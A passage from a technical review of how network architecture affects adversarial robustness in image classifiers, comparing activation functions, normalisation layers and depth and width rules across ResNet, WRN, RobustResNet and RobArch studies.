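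A test on ImageNet counts against larger receptive fields as the explanation for the hierarchical gain. Peng and colleagues enlarged the receptive fields of ResNet-50 by spacing out the filter weights, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Accuracy at 4/255 fell from 30.43% to 28.38%. The gain could instead come from the extra channels or from the longer path through up to seven convolutions per block. Neither group separated these effects.

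Squeeze-and-excitation modules reweight channels by multiplying each one by a factor computed from the average values of all channels. Huang and colleagues found that the standard module lowered the bottleneck network's PGD-20 accuracy from 57.49% to 56.87%. They added a skip connection that changes the factor from s to 1 + s, so the module can no longer switch a channel off. Peng and colleagues, in *Robust Principles*, found that the standard module helps on ImageNet. They attributed Huang and colleagues' CIFAR result to the reduction ratio of 16, which sets how far the module compresses the averages. But in their own CIFAR-10 test, that ratio raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WRN-22-10 from 48.38% to 48.89%, and only ratios of 32 and above lowered it. The conflict must have another cause, such as the different blocks or training losses.

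### The argument for smooth activation functions

The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so it jumps at zero. Cihang Xie and colleagues argued that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training, which uses gradients twice: once to create the attack images and once to update the weights. They tested the idea with Parametric Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU:

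$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the function stays close to ReLU, but its slope rises continuously from 0 to 1.

The group trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD. In the first experiment, the networks used ReLU in the forward pass and replaced its slope with the smooth one only when calculating gradients, so the trained networks were ordinary ReLU networks.

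| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Creating attack images | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Smoother gradients slightly strengthened a one-step attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, reducing the network's accuracy to 48.0%, compared with 48.7% under the usual attack. They also improved the weight updates, lowering the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. Extra computation was less effective. A second attack step raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered it by 1.8 points.

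Robustness improved further when the smooth function also computed the outputs. Parametric Softplus reached 38.7%. The best function was the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU, also called Swish), which multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

ResNet-50 with SiLU reached 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy. SiLU gained 9.3 points over ReLU without adding parameters, and put ResNet-50 ahead of ResNet-152 with ReLU, which is three times as deep and scored 39.4%.

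Unlike ReLU, most of these functions also produce non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, the group designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3%. They also tested the exponential linear unit (ELU), which is smooth only when its adjustable parameter equals 1. When the parameter was set to 2, which makes the slope jump at zero, robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points. A variant that is smooth at every parameter value lost only 0.5 points.

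These tests are good evidence that a jump in the activation function's slope hurts training on ImageNet, but they do not show that the smoothest function is best. SiLU was more robust than softplus with α = 1, even though softplus bends more gently at zero (its second derivative there is 1/4, against 1/2 for SiLU).

### Smooth functions on CIFAR and the role of weight decay

Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed from the start. Cihang Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth function similar in shape to SiLU, by 0.7 points. SiLU and ELU were significantly worse than ReLU. Their training errors were also higher, by 4.1% for SiLU and 10.6% for ELU, so the networks had trouble fitting even the training images. The group suspected that the training settings were the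 cause but left the question open.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD. Under a ten-step test attack, Softplus scored 54.30%, ReLU 53.58% and GELU 52.21%. ELU scored 52.08%, and only after they cut weight decay to a tenth of the usual value. Weight decay pulls a network's parameters slightly towards zero at every update. They found that a small change in its strength could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, about twice the gain from the whole RobustResNet block. An activation function can therefore come out ahead in a comparison at a single weight decay because that setting suits it.

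*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides further evidence for SiLU, which it combined with larger networks and weight averaging (keeping a running average of the weights during training). With additional unlabelled images, this combination reached 65.88% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 6.35 points above earlier work, but that result does not isolate SiLU's contribution.

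Shihua Huang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by testing ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU at three strengths of weight decay and choosing the best strength for each. They then compared the functions at several network sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Under their basic recipe of 100 epochs, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most cases. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging, the smooth functions did better than ReLU, SiLU in particular. Because the longer recipe changes several settings at once, this result does not show that training time made the difference. The group kept ReLU in the RobustResNet block.

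They also found that smooth activation functions work well only if weight decay is not applied to the normalisation parameters. After rescaling a channel, batch normalisation multiplies its values by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. Many training programs apply weight decay to all parameters, including γ and β, which shrinks the values that enter the activation function.

The algebra suggests why this would hurt smooth functions more than ReLU. For any positive number c,

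$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

so shrinking the inputs of ReLU only shrinks its outputs, and the next normalisation layer can largely undo that. SiLU changes its behaviour instead. It turns inputs of 2 and −2 into 1.76 and −0.24, treating them very differently. Inputs of 0.2 and −0.2 become 0.11 and −0.09, almost mirror images, as if the function were a straight line. A network whose activation functions are nearly straight lines loses much of its ability to represent complicated functions.

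Peng and colleagues replied in the supplement to *Robust Principles* that exempting the normalisation parameters from weight decay is the correct practice, followed by several popular code bases, and that smooth functions do improve robustness. This answers only part of the finding, because Huang and colleagues had already identified the exemption as crucial and tuned weight decay for each function, and ReLU still remained competitive under the basic recipe. The CIFAR results for the Ra networks also cannot show the effect of the activation function alone, because those networks differ from their baselines in depth, width and channel reweighting too.

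### Activation functions on ImageNet

The evidence for smooth functions is more consistent on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues replaced every ReLU in ResNet-50 and trained the networks with Fast-AT. The last three functions in the table are parametric, meaning they contain numbers the network learns during training. The last three columns give accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Activation function | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
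|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 45.05% | 33.12% | 14.80% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 46.21% | 34.07% | 14.68% |
| Parametric ReLU | 55.81% | 42.52% | 30.38% | 12.76% |
| Parametric SiLU | 56.38% | 44.90% | 33.76% | 15.40% |
| Parametric shifted SiLU | 57.43% | 44.44% | 32.22% | 13.71% |

SiLU gained 3.64 points at 4/255, much less than the 9.3 points that Cihang Xie and colleagues measured on the same architecture. Both groups trained with one-step attacks, but Peng and colleagues used 15 epochs instead of 100.

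Peng and colleagues overstated their results when they concluded that parametric functions harm robustness. Parametric SiLU was only 0.31 points behind SiLU at 4/255 and beat it at 8/255. It was also 3.33 points ahead of ReLU at 4/255. SiLU, the simpler function, is still preferable because the learned parameters brought no consistent benefit and clean accuracy was 1.81 points lower with them.

One-step training might exaggerate the value of smooth gradients, since Cihang Xie and colleagues found that a second attack step recovers some of the benefit. A comparison under standard adversarial training suggests that most of the gain remains. Peng and colleagues' nearly finished version of RobArch-S, which still used ReLU, scored 41.44% under AutoAttack. The final network, with SiLU and one fewer normalisation layer per block, scored 44.14%. Removing the layer probably accounts for little of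 the 2.70-point difference, because it had added only 0.40 points under Fast-AT.

The same group tested whether a ResNet-50 block needs all three of its ReLUs. They took the idea from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that has only one activation per block and gained clean accuracy from the reduction. In ResNet-50, removing one ReLU lowered robust accuracy, and removing two lowered it further, to an average of 24.84% at 4/255. Accuracy also depended on which ReLU remained. Blocks that kept only the ReLU after the addition scored 28.15%, while those that kept only the first scored 22.24%.

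### Normalisation layers

Instance normalisation computes each channel's average and spread separately for each image instead of over a whole batch, and group normalisation does the same for sets of channels. Shihua Huang and colleagues compared both with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet.

Instance normalisation was clearly worse than batch normalisation. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 49.34% against 51.43% on CIFAR-10, and 22.68% against 25.35% on CIFAR-100, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher on both. On Tiny-ImageNet its clean accuracy was only 17.25%, compared with 42.09% for batch normalisation. Group normalisation performed much closer to batch normalisation and was slightly better under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, with 55.82% against 55.36%, but batch normalisation had the best average rank across all tests.

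Peng and colleagues saw a similar collapse on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 with instance normalisation reached only 17.15% clean accuracy and 8.54% robust accuracy at 4/255. They reported that training barely converged, so the low robust accuracy mostly reflects how poorly the network had learned to classify images.

While the attack creates training images in adversarial training, batch normalisation layers can use either the statistics of the current batch or the running averages that the network will use at test time. Pang and colleagues compared the two options on six architectures and found that running averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. Two architecture papers that differ in this setting could therefore report different clean accuracies for the same network.

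Peng and colleagues also removed normalisation layers from the blocks of ResNet-50, which have one after each convolution. The table gives the results under Fast-AT.

| Layers removed from each block | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| First | 56.18% | 31.61% |
| Second | 56.04% | 31.34% |
| Third | 54.15% | 29.59% |
| First and second | 54.47% | 30.13% |
| First and third | 54.55% | 30.06% |
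| Second and third | 54.44% | 29.72% |

Dropping the first layer gained 1.18 points at 4/255 and slightly reduced the number of parameters. The third layer seems to matter most, perhaps because it controls the size of the values the block adds to the skip connection. Peng and colleagues dropped the first layer in all the RobArch networks, where the gain shrank to 0.40 points. They later measured standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.31 points for similar networks at 4/255, so the gain is only a little more than the largest of these. They did not include the change in the design principles for the Ra networks.

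## Dividing depth and width among the stages

Standard wide residual networks have the same number of blocks and the same widening factor in every stage, which puts most of their parameters in the last stage. Hanxun Huang et al., Shihua Huang et al. and Peng et al. tested other ways to divide blocks and channels among the stages, and all three groups ended up with a smaller last stage.

### The grid of 125 depth settings

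Hanxun Huang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each of its three stages (5-5-5). They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, and tested them with PGD-20.

The number of parameters was a poor guide to robustness. Some networks with about 20 million parameters beat networks with more than 80 million, and networks of about 20 million differed from one another by up to six points. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages (9-7-1) and scored about 54%, while the standard 5-5-5 scored about 52% and ranked 45th. The top five networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

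The highest of the 125 scores is probably due partly to luck, but a simpler test supports the same conclusion. When the group varied the depth of one stage and kept the other two at five blocks, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

With the 1:4:16 ratio of weights across the stages, the sizes of the 9-7-1 and 5-5-5 networks are roughly proportional to

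$$9 \times 1 + 7 \times 4 + 1 \times 16 = 53 \quad\text{and}\quad 5 \times (1 + 4 + 16) = 105$$

The 9-7-1 network has 22.2 million parameters, compared with 46.2 million for WRN-34-10. But computation depends on the total number of blocks, and the 9-7-1 network has 17 while WRN-34-10 has 15, so it needs about 14% more computation by direct count.

### The 10-10-4 width setting and WRN-34-R

The group then returned to five blocks per stage and varied the widening factor of one stage at a time, from 10 down to 2. Narrowing either of the first two stages to a factor of 4 lowered robustness. Narrowing the last stage to 4 raised robustness to about the level of the 9-7-1 network, but it fell again at a factor of 2.

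The resulting setting, 10-10-4, has 17.05 million parameters, fewer than WRN-34-10, and uses about 28% less computation. It is still about two points more robust, so added capacity cannot explain its advantage.

The last stage can be small, but removing it lowers the score. A network without it scored two points below WRN-34-10, while one with a single block and a widening factor of 2 in that stage matched WRN-34-10 with 70% fewer parameters.

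To build larger networks, the group multiplied all three widening factors by the same number.

| Multiplier | Widening factors | Parameters | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07M | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 5, 5, 2 | 4.27M | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 10, 10, 4 | 17.05M | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 15, 15, 6 | 38.33M | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 (WRN-34-R) | 20, 20, 8 | 68.12M | 88.12% | 55.35% |

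WRN-34-R has four times as many parameters as the 10-10-4 network but gains only 0.36 points under PGD-20. Because WRN-34-R also needs twice as much computation as its baseline, WRN-34-12, the smaller 10-10-4 network is better evidence for the design.

The group also narrowed the last stage of three other networks to 40% of its usual width: VGG-11, which has no skip connections; DenseNet-121, which has dense connections; and a network found by DARTS, an automated search method. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 0.51, 0.37 and 0.78 points respectively, while parameter counts fell by 37%, 14% and 62%. The paper lists identical AutoAttack figures for the altered DenseNet and DARTS networks, probably through a copying error, so those results are less reliable.

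### The Lipschitz argument and its limits

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explained their results with the Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

A low Lipschitz constant L limits how much a small perturbation can change a network's output. In a plain stack of layers, each weight matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value. ReLU never enlarges such a difference, so L is at most the product of these singular values.

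To estimate them, the group assumed that the weights are independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. A known result on random matrices then limits the expected factor for a layer with h_{j−1} inputs, h_j outputs and weights of standard deviation σ_j. Multiplying over all n layers gives

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

Widening a layer raises its factor, and adding a layer usually adds a factor above 1. The group concluded that larger networks tend to be less stable. But adversarial training needs capacity, so the best network would have to balance capacity and stability.

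The assumption of random weights is doubtful because training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. To support the assumption, the group plotted the distribution of weights in three layers of a trained WRN-34-10. But even a perfect bell curve would not show that the weights are independent, as the bound requires.

The bound also gives no reason to shrink the last stage in particular. Its factors multiply, so reducing the width of any stage by a given proportion lowers the bound by about the same proportion. WRN-34-R is a useful test. Compared with WRN-34-12, it changes the widening factor from 12 to 20 in the first two stages and from 12 to 8 in the last. Each stage has ten convolutions, and each of these contributes the square root of the change in width. If σ stays the same and the layers between stages are ignored, the bound for WRN-34-R is higher by a factor of

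$$\left(\frac{20}{12}\right)^{10} \times \left(\frac{8}{12}\right)^{5} \approx 22$$

WRN-34-R had a lower measured Lipschitz constant than WRN-34-12. The constant was estimated by attacking the test images with PGD-20 and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input, for the whole network and for each block.

Narrowing the early stages did not have the effect the bound implies either. A narrower first stage lowered the constant of its own blocks but not that of the whole network. A narrower second stage lowered both constants, but clean accuracy and robustness did not improve. The group pointed out that their theory covers only neighbouring layers, and suggested that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

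The measured Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of a network's output scores. Dividing all the scores by ten would divide the constant by ten without changing any decision, so part of any difference between networks may reflect how confident their predictions are. The case for a small last stage therefore rests on the accuracy results, not on the Lipschitz argument.

### How width affects stability

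The link between width and the Lipschitz constant came from earlier work on whole networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, observed that an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and the attack cannot change the prediction. They defined perturbation stability as the share of images whose prediction the attack cannot change, whether or not that prediction is correct.

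In 34-layer wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at the usual settings, clean accuracy rose with width but stability fell. At widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, clean accuracy was 76.26%, 84.44% and 84.90%, while stability was 69.33%, 68.27% and 67.25%. The widest network was slightly less robust than the middle one.

The group then changed the weight of the loss term that rewards stable predictions. This weight, 1/λ in the TRADES formula, is usually 6. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20.

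| Weight of the stability term | Widening factor 1 | Widening factor 5 | Widening factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| 9 | 48.01% | 55.34% | 55.29% |
| 12 | 47.87% | 55.61% | 55.98% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% |
| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% |

The best weight rises with width, from 9 to 12 to 18, and the widest network performs best once its weight is high enough. Retuning that weight improved its result by 2.25 points. In a version of standard adversarial training with a similar adjustable weight, WRN-34-10 improved even more, from 50.12% to 55.78%.

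Full tuning took 192 GPU hours for WRN-34-10, so the group designed a shortcut. They tuned a thin network, recorded the ratio between its two loss terms, and then trained the wide network with the weight adjusted automatically to keep that ratio. This reached 56.46% in 50 GPU hours.

These results weaken the evidence against width from the architecture searches. Hanxun Huang and colleagues searched with standard adversarial training at its default setting, and Shihua Huang and colleagues used TRADES with a weight of 6. Both choices put wide networks at a disadvantage. WRN-34-10 gained 2.25 points from retuning, about as much as it gained from the 10-10-4 configuration. Hanxun Huang and colleagues presented their design as an alternative to a stronger stability term, but they did not retune that term for each network, so the two gains may overlap.

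Wu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. They proved that in a fully connected network with H layers of width m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input grows at most in proportion to √(mH). The proof assumes that the weights stay very close to their starting values during training. The result is only an upper limit, although they did measure larger gradients at larger widths in wide residual networks.

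Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, found a more complicated relationship. They studied how far a small random perturbation moves the output on average. For a fully connected network with L layers, o outputs and a common choice of starting weights, the movement relative to the size of the perturbation is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{o}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + 1$$

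As the width m grows, the square root rises and the exponential falls. The bound peaks at m = L³/2, or 500 channels for ten layers, so extra width worsens the bound up to that point and improves it afterwards.

The effect of depth depends on the variance of the initial weights. With a variance of 2/m, which He and colleagues recommended for ReLU networks, the bound gets worse as depth increases. With 1/m, an older choice known as LeCun initialisation, the bound improves exponentially with depth, but deep networks become hard to train because the signal shrinks at every layer.

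Zhu and colleagues also worked out the bound of Hanxun Huang and colleagues in the same setting. It becomes

$$2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt{m}$$

which still grows exponentially with depth but contains the square root of the width only once, not once per layer. Starting weights are normally smaller in wider layers, and this cancels most of the effect of width.

Networks of 2 to 10 layers followed the predicted pattern in experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. However, Zhu and colleagues used fully connected networks with ordinary training, and they considered random perturbations, which are far weaker than attacks. Their results are a reason to distrust simple claims that width or depth is harmful, but they don't show how to divide blocks among the stages of a residual network.

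Other theoretical results support using wide networks. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network comes close to the lowest possible loss on attacked training images. The required width is polynomial in the depth and the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves a similar result for two-layer networks if the classes are well separated. Both results concern the training images, so they don't contradict the finding that wide networks are less stable.

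### RobustScaling

Shihua Huang and colleagues searched for a rule that sets depth and width together. They first varied each separately on CIFAR-10, testing 343 depth settings with 2 to 11 blocks per stage and 512 width settings with widening factors from 4 to 20.

Total depth and total width were not substantially correlated with robustness, and networks that used the same amount of computation differed widely in robustness. The group compared networks with equal total depth or equal total width, then averaged the settings of the best ones. This gave a ratio of 2:2:1 for the number of blocks in the three stages and 2:2.5:1 for their widening factors.

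They then fixed the computation and varied the balance between depth and width. With D_i as the number of blocks in stage i and W_i as its widening factor, the share of depth is

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

Robustness rose as depth's share of the sum of total depth and total width increased to about 0.7, then fell quickly. The final rule, RobustScaling, therefore sets the ratio of total depth to total width at 7:3.

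The smallest setting, A1, shows how the rule works. The stage ratios make total depth 5D₃ and total width 5.5W₃, so

$$\frac{5D_3}{5D_3 + 5.5W_3} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_3 \approx 2.57\,W_3$$

With seven blocks in the last stage, the depths are 14, 14 and 7. The last widening factor is 7/2.57, or about 2.73, and the other two are 5.45 and 6.82. Rounding gives 5, 7 and 3, and the share of depth is

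$$\frac{14 + 14 + 7}{(14 + 14 + 7) + (5 + 7 + 3)} = \frac{35}{50} = 0.7$$

In basic blocks, these factors give 80, 224 and 192 channels. The last stage has the smallest widening factor but still has more than twice as many channels as the first.

Under this rule, depth and width grow together. Computation is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, so doubling both multiplies it by eight. RobustResNet-A4, the largest setting, has 68 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, about twice the totals of RobustResNet-A1. It therefore takes 39.4 billion FLOPs, compared with 5.11 billion for A1.

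To test the rule without their new block, the group applied it to ordinary wide residual networks. The smallest resulting network, WRN-A1, was about as robust as WRN-34-R with 3.8 times fewer parameters and 3.8 times less computation. It also beat WRN-70-16 by about 1.8 points under CW-40, with 14 times fewer parameters and an eighth of the computation. Some of this gain may come from the fixed TRADES weight, which suits wide networks least, but none of it can come from added capacity.

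The figure of 0.7 has no significance in itself, because the formula adds two different kinds of quantity and the result depends on their units. If the group had measured width in units of eight base channels instead of 16, A1's share would be 35/65, or 0.54, for the same network.

### The width-to-depth ratio

RobustScaling applies to networks with three stages, but ImageNet networks usually have four. Peng and colleagues looked for a rule that works for any number of stages n. In *Robust Principles*, they defined the width-to-depth ratio as

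$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

where W_i is now the actual number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions. They left out the last stage because earlier work had already found that reducing it helps.

The researchers randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, and trained them on ImageNet with Fast-AT. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio of width to depth rose, although training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. For the most accurate 10% of networks at each of three perturbation limits, the ranges of ratios overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5.

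ResNet-50 is far outside this range. Its first three stages have 3, 4 and 6 blocks, with 64, 128 and 256 channels in the 3×3 convolutions:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{64}{3} + \frac{128}{4} + \frac{256}{6}\right) = 32$$

For Ra ResNet-50, the group changed the depths to 5-8-13-1 and the widths to 36, 72, 140 and 270:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{36}{5} + \frac{72}{8} + \frac{140}{13}\right) = 8.99$$

This change alone raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.59% to 33.87%, and clean accuracy from 56.05% to 57.85%. The number of parameters rose only slightly, from 25.7 million to 25.8 million.

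The published widths do not seem to match that size. If the outer widths are four times the inner ones, as in ResNet-50, a direct count gives only about 8 million parameters. The real 3×3 layers may therefore be wider than listed, which would make the true ratio higher than 8.99. The same method does reproduce the size of the Ra version of WRN-28-10.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues had tried their own rule on ResNet-50, also with Fast-AT. They narrowed the last stage to 40% of its original width, then widened the whole network to restore the original number of parameters. Accuracy at 4/255 rose by 0.66 points, from 30.48% to 31.14%, whereas the new depths and widths of Peng and colleagues raised it by 3.28 points. On ImageNet, a smaller last stage therefore seems to account for only part of the benefit of the 5-8-13-1 design.

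### Comparing the rules

The table gives both measures of shape for the three-stage networks. The shares of weights are approximate because they ignore the layers between stages. The ratios follow from the published depths and widths.

| Network | Blocks | Channels | Weights in last stage | Share of depth | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 5-5-5 | 160, 320, 640 | 76% | 0.33 | 48 |
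| Best depth setting | 9-7-1 | 160, 320, 640 | 30% | 0.36 | 32 |
| Best width setting | 5-5-5 | 160, 320, 256 | 34% | 0.38 | 48 |
| WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 320, 640, 512 | 34% | 0.24 | 96 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 80, 224, 192 | 25% | 0.70 | 10.9 |
| Ra WRN-28-10 | 14-16-3 | 128, 256, 512 | 38% | 0.58 | 12.6 |

Every redesigned network has between a quarter and two-fifths of its weights in the last stage, about half the usual share or less. WRN-34-R achieves this with a narrower last stage, Ra WRN-28-10 with fewer blocks there, and WRN-A1 with both. The reduction itself seems to matter more than how it is achieved.

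Shihua Huang's and Peng's groups also both favor deeper, narrower networks. WRN-A1 came from tests on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, yet its width-to-depth ratio of 10.9 falls within the range that Peng and colleagues found on ImageNet with one-step training. WRN-34-R is an exception, with twice the ratio of WRN-34-10. It still beat WRN-34-12, so a smaller last stage can help even in a wide, shallow network.

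Peng and colleagues reported that their version of WRN-34-12 did 1.75 points better than WRN-34-R under AutoAttack and 0.69 points better under PGD-20. But they copied the WRN-34-R results from the earlier paper instead of retraining the network, and their version also had a smooth activation function and channel reweighting. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about depth and width.

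The groups disagree on whether rules for depth and width can be combined. Hanxun Huang and colleagues combined their best settings and gained nothing over 10-10-4, while Shihua Huang and colleagues found that their joint rule beat separate scaling. For a small network under CW-40, the joint rule was about two points better than scaling depth alone and one point better than scaling width alone.

Much of this conflict comes from how the groups combined the settings. Combining 9-7-1 blocks with 10-10-4 widths leaves only about 1.4 million weights in the last stage, while WRN-A1, a network of similar total size, has about 4.7 million there. Shihua Huang and colleagues instead fixed the total computation, so a deeper network had to be narrower everywhere. The failure of the 2021 combinations therefore does not rule out a rule that sets depth and width together.

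Hanxun Huang and colleagues also rejected the combined networks because of the computation they required, reporting that 7-9-3 blocks with 10-10-4 widths take twice as much as WRN-34-10. A direct count gives 7.5 billion FLOPs for this combination and 6.7 billion for WRN-34-10. The increase is only about 12%, so computation was a weaker objection than it appeared.

A later result fits the preference for deeper, narrower networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from model size and amount of training data, to choose a network for a fixed training budget. The chosen network, WRN-82-8, is a standard design with 13 blocks per stage and 79 million parameters. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, one point more than the previous best network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters.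 The width-to-depth ratio of WRN-82-8 is 14.8, just above the recommended range, compared with 35 for WRN-70-16.

That gain may not come from the network's shape, because a smaller network can train on more images with the same computation. WRN-82-8 also keeps the usual large last stage, so a network can be highly robust without a smaller last stage, the one change all three groups agreed on.

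## From single ablations to complete network families

The best single changes to ResNet-50 do not necessarily make the best network when combined, so Peng and colleagues added the changes one at a time. At each step they trained the new network with Fast-AT, adjusted its widths to stay near 26 million parameters, and kept the change only if robust accuracy rose. This produced RobArch-S, which they enlarged into RobArch-M and RobArch-L.

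### From ResNet-50 to RobArch-S

The table gives accuracy after each change, both on clean images and under ten-step PGD at 4/255. The last column shows the gain from the same change on an otherwise unmodified ResNet-50.

| Change added | Clean | 4/255 | Gain in sequence | Gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 56.09% | 30.43% | | |
| Stages of 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks | 57.35% | 33.33% | +2.90 | +2.90 |
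| 3×3 convolutions in two groups, wider layers | 57.98% | 33.94% | +0.61 | +1.66 |
| Later downsampling and a wider stem | 57.82% | 34.86% | +0.92 | +2.65 and +1.63 |
| Channel reweighting | 60.57% | 36.61% | +1.75 | +2.21 |
| SiLU in place of ReLU | 62.04% | 39.48% | +2.87 | +3.64 |
| One fewer normalisation layer per block | 62.27% | 39.88% | +0.40 | +1.18 |

Together, the changes raised accuracy by 9.45 points at 4/255 and 6.18 points on clean images. Depth and SiLU contributed the most, and they matter even more against a stronger attack. At 8/255, the depth change added 2.85 points and SiLU added 2.52, out of a total gain of 6.38. Channel reweighting added only 0.51 points at 8/255 but 2.75 on clean images, so it mainly made the network a better classifier.

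The depths came from a test of 36 settings with three to six stages. Three-stage and four-stage networks were about equally robust, but the three-stage ones needed far more computation. The best five-stage network scored 29.88%, and the only six-stage one scored 20.00%. The test put extra stages at a disadvantage because each had 2,048 outer channels, as many as ResNet-50's last stage. The six-stage network exceeded the parameter budget even with one block per stage.

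RobArch takes its depth pattern, later downsampling and placement of channel reweighting from RegNet, a family of networks designed for clean accuracy. RegNet is therefore a more demanding baseline than ResNet-50. Under Fast-AT, RegNetY-3.2GF scored 34.82% with 19 million parameters and RegNetY-8GF scored 40.15% with 39 million. By linear interpolation, RobArch is about three points ahead of RegNetY at 26 million parameters and about one point ahead at 39 million.

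### The stem

ResNet-50's stem halves the height and width of the image twice, first with a 7×7 convolution and then with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. A 224×224 image reaches the first stage as a 56×56 grid. RobArch removes the pooling step and does the second halving in the first block of the first stage, so later blocks keep their usual resolutions. It also widens the stem from 64 to 96 channels, which adds only about 0.01 million parameters.

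Most of the benefit of later downsampling seems to come from dropping max-pooling. When Peng and colleagues removed the pooling step without moving its downsampling to a later layer, ResNet-50 scored 32.86%, close to the 33.08% with later downsampling. Every stage in the network without pooling processes four times as many positions, but the extra resolution brought no further gain.

The group also tried the stem of vision transformers, which cuts the image into separate square patches. Peng and colleagues extended this test in *Robust Principles* by letting the patches overlap. Patches overlap when the stride, the distance in pixels from the start of one patch to the start of the next, is smaller than the patch width.

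| Patch size | Stride | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 (no overlap) | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 2×2 | 2 (no overlap) | 56.38% | 31.91% |
| 4×4 | 3 | 55.75% | 32.41% |
| 4×4 | 2 | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4×4 | 1 | 56.72% | 33.20% |

Peng and colleagues concluded that smaller strides and overlap both help. Reducing the stride of a 4×4 patch increases both the overlap and the number of positions. The two effects are easier to separate in the two rows with a stride of 2, where overlapping patches scored 0.92 points more than separate ones. Going from separate 4×4 patches to separate 2×2 patches, which reduces the stride without adding overlap, gained only 0.23. Overlap, or the larger filter that produces it, therefore seems to matter more than the stride.

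### RobArch-M and RobArch-L

For RobArch-M, with 46 million parameters, Peng and colleagues compared a deeper version of RobArch-S with a wider one. The deeper version, with 7, 11, 18 and 1 blocks, reached 42.06% accuracy at 4/255, and the wider one reached 41.43%. For RobArch-L, with 104 million parameters, the wider network did better. Widening RobArch-M raised accuracy to 43.81%, while two deeper and narrower networks of the same size reached 43.09% and 42.85%. Larger kernels were the least effective use of the extra parameters at both sizes, and in the 104-million-parameter network they gave 40.70%, less than the smaller RobArch-M.

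The group concluded that a designer should add depth first and switch to width when depth stops helping. The evidence for this order is thin because it comes from one training run per network, and the choice for RobArch-M depended on a difference of 0.63 points.

### Why the gains have no unique shares

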